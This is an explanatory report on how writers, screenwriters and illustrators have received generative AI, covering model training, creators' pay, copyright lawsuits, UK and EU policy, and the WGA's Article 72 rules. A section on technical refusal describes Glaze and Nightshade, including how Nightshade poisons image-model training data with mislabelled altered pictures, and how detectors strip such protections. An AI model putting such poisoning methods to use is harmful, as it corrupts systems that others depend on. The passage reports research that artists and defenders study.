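# How creative professionals have received generative AI, and what their criticisms show about its shortcomings

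## Generative AI and the creative trades it entered

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video after learning patterns from a large body of existing work. Such programs go back decades, but few working writers or artists had reason to care about them until 2022, when image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, and then the chatbot ChatGPT, became available to the public. Novelists, screenwriters, illustrators, translators and musicians have argued about them since. Much of the argument depends on how the software works and how people in these trades earn a living.

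### How a language model writes a passage

A language model is a generative system that writes text. The U.S. Copyright Office defines it as a statistical model that represents language as the probability of the next word given the words before it (HHR Art Law, *Sneak Peak Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report*, 2025). In practice, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

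Suppose a writer has typed "She put the letter back in the". The model turns those tokens into numbers, runs them through its parameters (the billions of adjustable values that training has set) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability: perhaps 40 percent for "drawer", 30 percent for "envelope" and almost nothing for "aquarium", to use invented figures. The software then draws one token, usually with some randomness and a lean towards the likelier ones, adds it to the text and starts again with the longer text. A page of prose takes several hundred rounds. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

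P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A model that chooses one token at a time can still plan. Many current models first generate an outline or working notes, which then influence every later choice.

The probabilities come from training. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the developer runs text through the model, compares its prediction at each point with the token that follows, and adjusts the parameters to make that token a little more probable. The text is mostly web pages that automated crawlers have collected, along with books, academic papers and computer code. Much of it is under copyright, and developers often did not ask the owners for permission. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, processed 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), which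 is very roughly the length of fifty million novels.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with five more questions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own account of their model, divides this process into three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers to the same request, which makes the accepted answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that score well, often on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. No program can check in that way whether a scene is good, so the training signal for fiction has to come from the preferences of people or other models.

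Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. Olmo 3's post-training used 45 billion tokens, under one percent of the total. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo recipe, used 2.1 million sample answers and then 150,000 pairs, and more than a fifth of the sample answers were mathematics problems and Python exercises. Yet post-training largely determines how an assistant sounds. The same base model can also be post-trained in more than one way. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares base models with their post-trained versions, describes two lines of post-training from a single Olmo 3 base, one for explicit reasoning and the other for conversation.

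People who use a finished model can change what it writes in two further ways. Prompting means steering it with written instructions and examples, as when a novelist pastes in three chapters and asks for a fourth. This leaves the parameters unchanged, and the effect lasts only while the instructions and examples remain in the text the model is continuing. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a chosen body of text, such as one author's books. This changes the parameters, so the effect persists without any instructions. Fine-tuning needs much less text than pretraining; a dozen novels come to one or two million tokens. Most people who have a view of AI prose formed it by typing a short prompt to a post-trained assistant, and what they saw may not be true of a fine-tuned model or a base model.

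Image generators also learn from a huge stock of existing work, in their case captioned pictures. Many start from random visual noise and remove it in small steps, each bringing the picture closer to the user's description. Video generators extend this process across frames. Music generators either apply it to sound or predict sound piece by piece, much as a language model predicts text. Prompting and fine-tuning also work with all three.

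### How writers and other creators earn their living

Writing for the big American studios is union work. The Writers Guild of America and the studios negotiate a contract, the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), that sets pay, credit and working terms. Film jobs under the MBA proceed in steps, which may include a treatment (a prose account of the story), then a first draft, then a second. The studio may then hire the same writer or another one for a rewrite or a lighter pass called a polish.

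The Writers Guild of America's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026) sets minimum fees for films that cost $5 million or more. In the year from May 2026, the minimum for an original screenplay with treatment is $173,215, including $69,228 for the first draft. The minimum is $46,152 for a rewrite and $23,077 for a polish. Many writers get much more. The Writers Guild of America East's *Screen Compensation Guide* (2025), which draws on nearly 800 high-budget deals, found a median of $450,000 for deals that guaranteed only a first draft and $200,000 for a single rewrite. Among writers with no screen credit, the medians were $300,000 and $100,000, though the $300,000 figure comes from a fairly small sample. These are fees per deal, before the agent's commission, and a writer may go a long time between deals.

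A first draft pays better than a rewrite on either set of figures, and at the minimums the difference is a third. Screenwriters therefore stand to lose substantial income if a studio can give them machine-made pages and call the job a rewrite. That worry was one of several behind the 2023 writers' strike. Writers' health insurance also depends on their fees. Under the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* (2026), a writer will need to earn $53,773 in a year to qualify from July 2027, which is more than one rewrite pays at the minimum.

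The production company proposes who should get a film's writing credits, and the writers can accept the proposal or agree on a different one. If they cannot agree, three Guild members read the drafts and decide. The Writers Guild of America East's *Screen Credits Manual* explains that these arbiters do not know one another's names and must weigh each writer's contribution to the final script, not the quality of the work. The basic threshold for a "Screenplay by" credit is a contribution of more than 33 percent, according to *Who decides who gets credit for writing a movie?*, and some writers who worked on a film get no writing credit.

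The screenwriter John August points out that credit matters for more than pride, because it determines who receives residuals, the payments for later reuse of a film or programme. In an example from the Writers Guild of America's *Residuals Survival Guide* (2025), a studio licenses a cinema film to Netflix for $2.5 million, and the credited writers receive 1.2 percent, or $30,000. If the film has a separate story credit, a quarter of that goes to the story and three quarters to the screenplay. An uncredited writer receives none of it, whatever the original fee. A dispute over whether software can count as an author of a script is therefore partly about who receives this money.

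Novelists have no minimum of this sort. In traditional publishing, a literary agent sells the book to a publisher and takes 15 percent of what the author earns from it, according to the book editor Matesic. The publisher pays an advance against future royalties. According to Penguin's *Book advances and royalties*, the publisher usually bases its offer on estimates of the book's costs and sales, and pays in instalments on signing, on delivery of the final manuscript and on publication. With an advance of $20,000 and a royalty of $2 a copy (invented but plausible figures), the author receives nothing more until 10,000 copies have sold, unless the sale of translation or film rights covers the advance sooner. If the book sells badly, the author keeps the advance and the publisher bears the loss, according to the agent in Electric Literature's *An Agent Explains the Ins and Outs of Book Deals*.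 Self-published authors have no publisher or advance and earn only from sales, so they depend on readers finding their books in an online shop.

Most authors do not earn a living from all of this combined. The Authors Guild (2023) surveyed 5,699 published authors in the United States and found that those who wrote full time had a median income of $10,000 from their books in 2022. Including related work such as editing, teaching, speaking, journalism and copywriting (writing advertisements and other commercial text), the median was $20,000. Income varied widely by genre, with full-time romance writers earning a median of $31,725 from books and literary novelists $5,000.

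Copywriting, illustration and translation are trades, but they also provide income that supports many careers in more personal work. People often move between them, and the Society of Authors, a British union with 12,500 members, represents writers, illustrators and literary translators. Clients usually pay freelancers by the job, the hour or the word, without an agreement like the MBA to keep rates up. A company that needs a product description seldom cares who wrote it, so this work looks easier to replace than a novel by a well-known author. A novelist could therefore lose the income that supports their fiction even if they keep all their readers.

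### From November 2022 to December 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Writers Guild was on strike from 2 May to 27 September 2023, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA from 14 July to 9 November; AI was an issue in both disputes. In its settlement, the Guild reserved the right to argue that the contract or other law forbids training AI on its members' scripts, according to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2023 WGA MBA* (2023). OpenAI first showed its video generator Sora in February 2024. In May 2025 the U.S. Copyright Office addressed AI training in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*. More than 4 million books came out in the United States that year, a third more than in 2024. The Week's *When bots write books* (2026) cites a National Bureau of Economic Research study that found AI-generated text in about half of the 2025 books on sale at Amazon, up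 from 23 percent in 2023. A new Guild contract took effect on 2 May 2026; it keeps the 2023 AI terms and requires studios to notify the Guild if they license writers' work for training commercial AI systems. In July a deal worth over $2 million for a debut novel collapsed over suspected AI use, though the author said he had used AI only for research. In September *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported on a study that had found thousands of self-published books on Amazon to be at least half machine-generated. By December 2026 the leading models were several generations newer than the one ChatGPT launched with.

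Research on AI writing has trouble keeping that pace. Experiments with human readers take months to run and more months to publish, and many published ones tested models that their developers have since replaced. Even *Represented but misread*, which appeared in November 2026, works partly with OLMo 2, a model from November 2024, and with nothing larger than 12 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. The researchers had a good reason to use OLMo, since its developers release a copy of the model after each stage of post-training, which lets outsiders see what each stage does. Still, such results mean little without the model's name and date. A 2023 model's failure at a task is weak evidence about a 2026 model, while a success is more likely to hold, though not certain to, because a new round of post-training can make a model's prose worse.

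### Four responses

Creators have responded to generative AI in four main ways. Some object that developers trained the models on books, scripts and pictures without asking the people who made them. Better output would not resolve this objection.

Others, most prominently the screenwriters' union, insist that creators should decide whether and how AI is used in their work. Many of them would accept the tools as long as studios and publishers could not impose them or use them to cut creators' fees or credits.

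Some people argue that a machine cannot make art at all, because art needs someone who has lived, means something by the work and makes choices accordingly. On this view, even a flawless machine-made novel would lack what makes a novel art.

Many creators use generative AI tools for research, outlines, comments on a draft or the prose itself. They ask whether the tools make the work better or quicker, and they tend to find that the answer varies by task.

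One person can hold several of these positions at once. The Guild bargains over how studios may use AI while keeping open its claim about training, and a novelist may resent what a chatbot was trained on and still use it to look for holes in a plot. The positions are still distinct, because a fair licence would satisfy someone whose only complaint was about consent but not someone who thinks machines cannot make art.

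## The objection that models were built on work taken without consent

Many creators object to how developers built generative AI, whatever they think of its output. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of machine-generated stories, gives the novelist Ben Lerner as an example. ChatGPT can write a passable imitation of Lerner, almost certainly because OpenAI trained it on his books. Unless he made a private deal with OpenAI, the company used them "without consent, compensation, or disclosure".

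Creators who make this complaint want developers to ask permission before training on a work, to pay for it and to credit the person who made it. A developer could meet one of these demands without meeting the others. For example, a levy on AI companies, shared among authors, would pay people who never had a chance to refuse. If a poet agreed to license poems for free, the developer would have permission without paying.

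Credit is harder to arrange than permission or payment. Training mixes the influence of each book with that of everything else across billions of parameters, so a chatbot cannot reliably name the novels that influenced a sentence it has written. A developer can still publish a list of what it trained on. Creators also need that list because they cannot refuse or charge for a use they do not know about. The Writers' Guild of Great Britain's campaign page, *Writers and AI*, carries a petition to make AI firms disclose their training data.

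### The charge of theft

Much of what creators know about the training data comes from journalists and researchers. In November 2024 Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that companies including Apple, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia had trained models on a data set of film and television subtitles. The A.V. Club's *Writers Guild demands studios start suing tech companies for AI plagiarism* reports that the data included dialogue from every Best Picture nominee between 1950 and 2016, more than 600 episodes of The Simpsons and all of The Wire. The British Film Institute put the number of film and television scripts in AI training data at 130,000, according to the OECD's *BFI Report Reveals AI Trained on 130,000 Copyrighted Scripts Without Consent* (2025).

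Illustrators have similar evidence. Publishers Weekly reports that the cover of Chris Haughton's picture book *A Bit Lost* appeared 88 times in one data set, and that the image generator Midjourney could produce a squirrel in his style on request. His case comes from *Brave New World?*, a January 2026 report by five British creators' organisations.

Creators usually call this theft. In November 2026, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and other British actors accused AI companies of "industrial-scale theft of artistic works", according to The News International's *Why are British actors angry over AI companies?* (2026). But their letter was mainly about digital copies of performers.

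Jack Thorne, who wrote the television series *Adolescence* and is president of the Writers' Guild of Great Britain, made a different comparison in a September 2026 speech at London's Southbank Centre, describing writers as facing "our moment of enclosure", as Woodley (2026) reports in *Writers are facing our moment of enclosure*. During enclosure, mostly between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, English landowners fenced off common land, and people who had grazed animals there lost the right to do so.

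The parallel is inexact because a copyrighted script was never common land. It fits better if the common is the habit of learning from one another's work, which all writers share and a few companies have now turned into a product. Thorne wanted urgent action from the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and complained that the government was staring at AI "with eyes wider than Bugs Bunny".

American screenwriters usually cannot sue over the use of their scripts, because the studios own the copyright and only the owner can sue. On 11 December 2024 the Writers Guild of America wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Disney, Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery, demanding that they take legal action against AI developers. The Guild based its demand on its contract, the MBA, in a letter that The A.V. Club printed in full. Some writers of original scripts keep "separated rights" under the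 contract, and the Guild argued that these writers also keep the right to use their material for AI training. Under Article 50 the studios hold such reserved rights "in trust", so on the Guild's reading they have a fiduciary duty (a legal duty to act in the writers' interest) to defend those rights. The studios declined to comment or did not respond, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Writers Guild demands studios stop tech companies from training AI* (2024).

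Exactly a year after that letter, Disney announced that it would license hundreds of its characters to OpenAI's video generator Sora for three years and invest in the company. The Writers Guild of America East's *WGA on Disney-Sora Licensing Deal* (2025) told members that OpenAI and others had "stolen vast libraries of works" that the studios owned and Guild members had created. Disney had the right to consent as the copyright owner, but that did not mean the writers had consented, and the notice that the 2026 MBA requires for training licences does not let writers veto them.

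### What creators say they would accept

In the largest survey on the question, the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS) surveyed 13,574 of its members. The ALCS is a British body that collects fees for secondary uses of writers' work, such as photocopying, and pays them to the writers. According to Publishers Weekly, many members did not oppose training as long as they had given permission (91 percent), received fair compensation (96 percent) and got appropriate credit (87 percent). Some 81 percent would welcome collective licensing, in which one body licenses many authors' works together and divides the fees, and 72 percent wanted to keep a right to opt out. However, 77 percent did not know whether AI companies had used their work, and only 7 percent of those who knew it had been used had given permission.

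Liang, Barrington and colleagues (2025), in *Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI*, found writers much less accommodating. They surveyed 419 members of the Australian Society of Authors in late 2024, and 79 percent said they would not allow training on their existing works, paid or not. For future works, 77 percent said the same. Most of the minority who would agree wanted money. Of these, 35 percent set a minimum of between $1,000 and $10,000 per work, 10 percent between $10,000 and $100,000, and 4 percent more than that. Judging by the percentages, fewer than 70 people named a price, so the survey is a poor guide to what licences would cost.

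Four in five British authors welcome licensing, while four in five Australian authors refuse it. The samples differ, and both are self-selected, but the difference in questions probably matters more. ALCS asked under what conditions training would be acceptable, and about a scheme for the whole profession, while the Australian question was whether authors would license their own books. A novelist could sensibly support a collective scheme with a right to opt out, and then opt out. ALCS also has an interest in the answer, since it would be a natural body to run such a scheme.

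The Australian researchers doubt that money explains the refusals. They reason that if it did, authors would have been more willing to allow the use of older works, which earn less, and they were not. This is suggestive, but nobody in the survey had a real offer, so refusing did not mean giving up any money. If many authors would still refuse a real offer, however generous, payment alone would not answer the objection.

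Interviews give a better idea of the reasons. Katy Gero and colleagues (2025) interviewed 33 creative writers about the use of writing as training data. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) summarizes the writers as supporting "creative chains", in which each writer builds on earlier ones and is built on in turn. They also wanted respect for human creativity, expected to have little control over what happened, and worried more about imbalances of power than about the technology itself. So whether they objected to learning from someone's book depended on who was doing it and at what scale.

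### The developers' reply

Developers reply that they do not need permission, at least in the United States. American law allows some unlicensed copying as "fair use". Courts weigh the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the original. A use is transformative if it has a new purpose or character and does not merely replace the original.

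OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes training as "transformative, non-expressive analytical uses" that do not substitute for the works or harm their markets. The term "non-expressive" is important because copyright protects an author's expression, not facts, ideas or the general patterns of language, and OpenAI argues that its models learn those patterns.

The Trump administration agrees. In the *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), Justice Department lawyers argue that a developer who copies a newspaper article to build an interactive tool is using it for a different purpose from the article's own, which is to inform or entertain a reader. They cite Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. If learning from a book and then competing with its author were infringement, they argue, Didion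 would have owed Hemingway something every time she published.

Most writers would accept the point about Didion, and the ones Gero interviewed supported this kind of influence from one writer to the next. They object to comparing her with OpenAI. Didion was one reader who wrote a few books over a long career, while OpenAI copied millions of works and has over a billion users a week. The law may still treat the two alike, but the example does not show that it should.

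Developers and their allies also doubt that licensing could work. Law professor Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, argues that licensing content at internet scale is impossible. The Justice Department adds that only the largest technology companies could afford the fees, and that old media companies would collect most of them. Sag's argument is persuasive for ordinary web pages, whose countless authors nobody could trace, but much less so for books and films, whose owners are usually easy to find. OpenAI itself has partnerships with more than twenty publications. Even the Justice Department notes that the president has encouraged Congress to consider collective licensing, though without deciding when developers would need a licence.

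OpenAI complains that The New York Times, which is suing it, used OpenAI's technology on a Pulitzer-winning story. Buying a product does not waive a claim about how the seller made it, so this has little bearing on the newspaper's legal rights. It is more awkward for people who write for publishers, because a publisher can sue over training, license its archive and use the tools in its own offices, all without asking its authors. Less than one percent of the Australian respondents had received any money for AI training through a publishing agreement. When a Melbourne publisher did ask its authors to agree to AI licensing, the novelist Laura Jean McKay compared this to "being asked to sign our own death warrant".

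### Bartz and Kadrey

Two federal judges in California ruled on training within two days of each other in June 2025. In one of the cases, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which three authors brought, Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use and called it "transformative—spectacularly so". But he held that it was not fair use for Anthropic to download millions of books from pirate sites and keep them as a permanent library. Facing a trial over the pirated copies, the company agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

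Authors' organisations welcomed the sum, which is more per book than the minimum set by at least half of the Australians willing to sell. But the money was for piracy, not for training. Under Alsup's reasoning, a company may buy one copy of a novel, scan it and train on it without asking or crediting the author, who would receive only the royalty on that sale. American copyright law gives novelists no general right to credit anyway.

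In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also thought training highly transformative, but he gave more weight to its effect on the market. He reasoned that a model trained on copyrighted books can help people produce endless competing books, which could reduce human authors' sales and their incentive to write, even if the new books copy no lines from existing ones. Under this theory, called market dilution, he thought developers would generally have to pay for training material. He still ruled for Meta, because the authors who sued had barely argued the point. As Sag stresses, his remarks on market dilution are therefore dicta, meaning that they were not needed for the decision and do not bind other courts.

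The Justice Department makes two arguments against the theory. The first is that training and output are separate uses, and training shows nothing to the public, so it cannot replace any book. The second is that a machine-made thriller that copies no protected passage from a human one competes with it only as all thrillers compete, since nobody owns a genre. Chhabria himself acknowledged that this kind of indirect harm had never decided a case. However, the U.S. Copyright Office has supported a similar theory, and Sag concedes in his own brief that "indirect expressive substitution" may count as a market harm in appropriate circumstances.

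Market dilution is the legal theory before the courts that comes closest to what working writers fear. It is also the hardest to prove, because plaintiffs have to show lost sales and trace them to the models. Experiments that fine-tune models on authors' books have entered the fair-use debate for this reason. Even if the theory succeeded, the ruling would rest on harm to the market for authors' work. It would not uphold the objection to taking that work without consent, and an author who holds that objection might lose a later case if the market harm turned out to be small.

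### The New York Times case and the position in late 2026

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. A federal court in New York is hearing the case together with related suits by book authors and other publishers. On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organisations each asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the main questions without a trial. The book authors filed their own request, the *Class Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law* (2026). PPC Land reports that OpenAI counted 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million chat logs, and that the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken.

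The two numbers are evidence on different questions. The rate of fewer than one chat in 800,000 is good evidence that people do not use ChatGPT to read newspaper articles for free. It is irrelevant to the complaint about consent, which would stand even if the model never repeated a sentence. Stein has to decide how much each fact matters in law.

Outside groups have backed both sides. On 29 and 30 October the Writers Guild of America West joined two amicus briefs (arguments from people who are not parties to a case) supporting the plaintiffs, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* page. One of them, which the actors', directors' and musicians' unions also joined, emphasises the use of members' scripts, programmes and music without consent. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI quoted twenty briefs on its own side, including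 the government's, and that the ruling was still pending on 2 November. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) suggests that a win for the New York Times could severely disrupt AI companies' business models, and that a loss could weaken publishers' control over their content.

Other courts may rule first, or disagree. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a district court had already rejected a fair-use defence, though Ross used the copied material to build a legal search tool, not a generative model. In the *Mosaic LLM* case in San Francisco, publishers' groups have filed in opposition to a developer's request for judgment (Association of American Publishers, 2026). The court set a hearing for 30 October.

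### Policy in Britain and the European Union

The British government at first preferred a new copyright exception that would let AI companies train on any work unless its owner opted out. IBC reported that Sandi Toksvig, then president of the Writers' Guild of Great Britain, said this would let tech companies "take what they like, when they like". The government retreated from that preference in its report of 18 March 2026. The Guild called this change a win for collective action, according to Advanced Television's *WGGB welcomes government report on copyright, AI* (2026).

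Creators had stopped a change they disliked but had not gained a new law. At a meeting in Parliament that June, the MP John McDonnell said "we're not getting very far in terms of firm legislative commitments", according to The Freelance's *ʻNo means no’* (2026). Later that month, an *Open letter to Andy Burnham* (2026) urged him to drop his party's position on AI. The actors were still asking for legislation at the end of November.

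The European Union already has an opt-out system. A 2019 directive lets companies mine works they can lawfully access unless the owner has expressly reserved the right, and the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The system may change. The EU has consulted on copyright and generative AI, and the Writers Guild of America West responded in November 2026.

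Creators dislike opt-outs of this kind because they don't think the work of opting out should fall to them. An author has to find out about the system, mark every copy correctly and hope that crawlers comply. Authors also can't mark copies that other people have posted. This objection is compatible with 72 percent of ALCS members wanting opt-out rights, because they were asked about collective licensing, which would pay authors who don't opt out, while a copyright exception would not.

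### Refusal by technical means

Some artists use software to protect their work rather than wait for courts or governments to act. Glaze, which Shawn Shan, Ben Zhao and colleagues at the University of Chicago released in 2023, makes small changes to a picture before the artist posts it online. It is meant to counter a common form of imitation, in which someone fine-tunes an image generator on a few dozen works by one artist and then asks for new pictures in that style.

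An image generator does not handle a picture as a person sees it. Software called a feature extractor first turns the picture into a list of numbers that represent its content and style. Glaze takes the artist's picture, x, and makes a second version, x*, in a very different style, such as a charcoal portrait redone as an abstract painting. It then searches for a small change, δ, that makes the original look like the second version to the extractor, F:

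minimise distance(F(x + δ), F(x*)), while keeping the visible size of δ below a limit p

When Glaze is applied to a charcoal portrait, a person still sees a charcoal portrait with, at most, some faint texture, but a model that trains on it learns an abstract style and links that style to the artist's name. In the developers' own tests, which included the judgements of working artists, Glaze disrupted imitation more than 92 percent of the time under normal conditions and more than 85 percent against the countermeasures they tried.

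Nightshade, from the same laboratory, is meant to harm the model. It alters a picture of a dog so that the extractor detects a cat, while the caption still reads "dog". A model that trains on enough such pictures starts to draw cats when users ask for dogs. The attack needs few pictures because even a huge dataset contains relatively few examples of any one thing. The researchers corrupted a single prompt in Stable Diffusion XL with fewer than 100 altered images. They hope to make unlicensed scraping risky enough that developers prefer to pay.

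Neither defence has held up well against determined attempts to get round it. Robert Hönig and colleagues (2024) found that simple steps, such as adding noise to a protected picture and then enlarging it with off-the-shelf software, removed most of the protection from Glaze and similar tools. In 2025 Hanna Foerster and colleagues presented LightShed, which detected Nightshade images with 99.98 percent accuracy and could remove the changes. Artists are at a lasting disadvantage because a picture goes online with whatever protection exists that day, and anyone who has saved a copy can wait for a better way to clean it. Glaze still makes casual imitation harder, which may be enough against someone who wants a quick copy of a little-known illustrator's style, but it is not a reliable defence against a large company.

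Writers have even fewer ways to protect their work. Software can slightly change millions of values in a picture without anyone noticing, but readers will notice if the words in a sentence change. Developers can easily remove invisible characters placed between the letters. The main alternative is to block crawlers, and OpenAI gives website owners a way to tell its crawlers to stay away. That works only for sites the writer controls and crawlers that follow the instruction, so it does nothing about a copy of a novelist's book in a pirate library.

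## The demand that writers keep control, and what unions have won

Writers have few technical ways to keep their work from AI developers, but American screenwriters have used their contract to limit what studios can do with the finished models. Their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), accepts that some members will want to use generative AI, but insists that the writer should make that choice and that no writer should lose pay or credit because a studio has brought in machine-written pages.

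The demand for control is separate from the demand for consent. A writer could believe that OpenAI stole thousands of scripts and still see the value of a rule that stops studios from using the resulting AI to cut writers' fees. The demand for control becomes more pressing as AI writing improves, because a studio has little reason to hand a writer an unusable draft and call the job a rewrite.

### How AI became an issue in the 2023 strike

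ChatGPT appeared a few months before the Guild was due to negotiate a new MBA. Henerson (2026) recalls that studios were already looking for ways to give more work to fewer writers, and that AI looked like a further threat. The Guild proposed that AI should not write or rewrite scripts or serve as source material, and that studios should not train it on members' work. The studios rejected this and offered annual meetings about new technology. They responded similarly to a demand that screenwriters be guaranteed a second paid step. According to a table of proposals that the WGA (2023) drew up on 1 May, the studios offered meetings to educate executives about unpaid work.

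Studios have long been reluctant to agree to rules for technology they are not yet using. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* calls the resulting 2023 impasse over AI "strike-inducing", though writers also walked out over pay, streaming residuals and the size of writing staffs. The strike lasted 148 days (DLA Piper, 2023) and ended with a contract that included a new section on generative AI, Article 72.

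### The rules in Article 72

*What the 2023 Hollywood Writers' Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reprints the article in full. The article's premise is that software is not a person and so cannot be a "writer" under the MBA. Its output is therefore not "literary material", the contract's term for the stories, treatments and scripts that earn writers their pay and credits. So a studio cannot list a chatbot as co-writer or give it a share of the residuals.

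Under this rule, a studio may still generate a script with AI, give it to a writer and tell the writer to use it, as the law firm Akin Gump explains in *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*. The Guild's summary, that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material", makes the rule sound like a ban on machine-written scripts, which is broader than what it says.

When a writer uses AI with the company's consent, the result counts as literary material, and the writer gets full pay and credit for it. Identical pages can be literary material or not, depending on who generated them. This rule makes sense as a way to stop employers from using software to reduce a writer's fee, though it would be a strange way to measure human authorship.

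Under a second rule in the MBA, AI pages from the studio count as neither "assigned material" nor "source material." Assigned material is what a studio gives a writer to work from, and it lowers the writer's minimum fee. Source material is an existing work, such as a novel, on which the script is based, and it can keep the writer from getting a story credit. The studio also cannot use AI pages to deny a writer separated rights, which some writers of original scripts keep.

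This protection covers only pages that nobody has previously published or exploited. A studio is not allowed to publish AI text just to get around the rule. But if it buys the film rights to a novel that a stranger generated with AI and sold on Amazon, the protection does not seem to apply, because the novel has already been published. The screenwriter may then get the lower fee for adapting it. This was a remote possibility in 2023, but it is more likely today because so many self-published books contain machine-generated text.

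The text that the WGA (2023) published gives both the writer and the company a veto over the writer's use of AI. A writer who wants to use it must get the company's consent and follow its policies, and the company may refuse, for instance because AI use could weaken its copyright in the script. The company may not require a writer, "as a condition of employment", to use a program that generates script text, but it may require other kinds of AI program, such as a plagiarism checker. The Authors Guild says the ban on requiring writers to use text generators mattered especially in television, where writers feared that studios would use AI to cut writing staffs drastically or replace them.

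Writers and studios can each veto the use of AI, which gives writers less control than the Guild's position suggests. A screenwriter who works better with a chatbot has no recourse if the studio forbids it. The ban on requiring writers to use AI applies to conditions of employment, so it offers little protection from informal pressure, such as an executive hinting that the last writer was faster with it.

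A studio must also disclose that pages are AI-written when it tells a writer to base a script on them. The Writers Guild of America West says this duty covers any material that AI generated or that incorporates AI output. The article's wording is narrower and might not cover notes that an executive drafted with a chatbot.

Article 72 does not settle whether developers may train AI on scripts. Writers and the Guild keep whatever claims they have, and Fortune (2023) noted that this left the matter to the legal system. The studios agreed to meet the Guild at least twice a year, if it asks, to discuss how they use AI and plan to use it.

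### What a studio pays for a machine-written script

Article 72 includes a worked example, to which current prices can be added. Suppose that before May 2027 a studio generates a full screenplay for a film costing $5 million or more, gives it to a writer with no other material and asks for a rewrite. The fees come from the AMPTP's *2026 WGA Basic Agreement Wage Rate Tables* (2026). (The AMPTP, or Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, bargains for the studios.)

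If a person had written the script, the studio would owe at least $46,152 for the rewrite. Because software wrote it, the studio has to pay as if the writer had started from nothing. That means the minimum for a screenplay, plus an extra payment that applies when there is no assigned material:

$103,822 + $23,077 = $126,899

The writer gets $80,747 more than the rewrite minimum, or about 2.7 times as much. On a cheaper film the fee roughly doubles.

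| How the contract classes the job | Film costing $5 million or more | Film costing less |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | $46,152 | $30,273 |
| "Page-one rewrite", if the writer's contract uses that term | $57,500 | $31,500 |
| Screenplay with no assigned material | $126,899 | $61,990 |

If the studio then hires a second writer to revise the first writer's version, the second writer gets the ordinary rewrite fee, and the first writer's script counts when the Guild decides credits. Together the two writers receive at least $173,051, whereas they would have received $92,304 if the AI-generated draft had counted as an ordinary script.

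The first writer may also be owed a paid rewrite. The 2026 MBA guarantees one to anyone hired to write a first draft for up to 225 percent of the minimum. The Guild treats the writer in this example as the screenplay's first writer, so the guarantee arguably applies, though the example does not mention it.

At these rates, a studio saves nothing on writers' fees by generating the first draft. The rule helps established screenwriters less, because they usually earn well above the minimum. In the Writers Guild of America East's *Screen Compensation Guide*, the median high-budget deal for a single rewrite was $200,000, already more than $126,899. A writer who normally gets that much can cite Article 72 and ask for a first-draft fee, but the contract does not oblige the studio to pay one. The contract protects writers' credit whatever their fee.

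The rule also works only if the studio hires a writer. Article 72 does not forbid a company from filming a machine-written script that no writer has touched, though a studio considering this would probably worry more about whether it could own the copyright.

### The 2026 contract

The next negotiation was much quieter. The two sides announced a tentative deal on 4 April 2026, after less than a month of talks, according to *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* (Ulaby, 2026). The deal runs for four years instead of the usual three, until 1 May 2030. It keeps everything in Article 72 and adds one duty, to give the Guild written notice of training licences.

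Under the text that the WGA (2026) published, this duty applies only when a studio receives compensation for a licence to an unaffiliated company. That company must be training a commercially available system that is open to the public and creates new outputs. The clause does not require a studio to tell the Guild when it trains an in-house model on its scripts or, it seems, when it lets a vendor use them to build a private tool for its staff. After a notice, the Guild can ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". The clause sets no deadline for the notice, so the Guild may hear of a licence only after the studio has signed it.

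The Guild had wanted payment. John August co-chaired its negotiating committee and discussed the deal in *Sidecast* (2026). Before the talks, he told The Hollywood Reporter that one goal was "to stake a claim" and that studios that used members' writing to enable AI outputs "must compensate us". The quotation comes via The Slop, an AI-written news site and a weak source, but it fits the text of the contract. The contract's words "if any" leave open whether writers will receive anything.

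Critics thought the Guild had settled for little. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* (2026) called the summary "fairly light" on AI and judged that the contract would make licensing scripts only slightly more onerous for studios. It also noted that the Guild had agreed to go an extra year without being able to strike. The Guild was in an awkward position during the talks because dozens of its own West Coast employees had been on strike against it since February.

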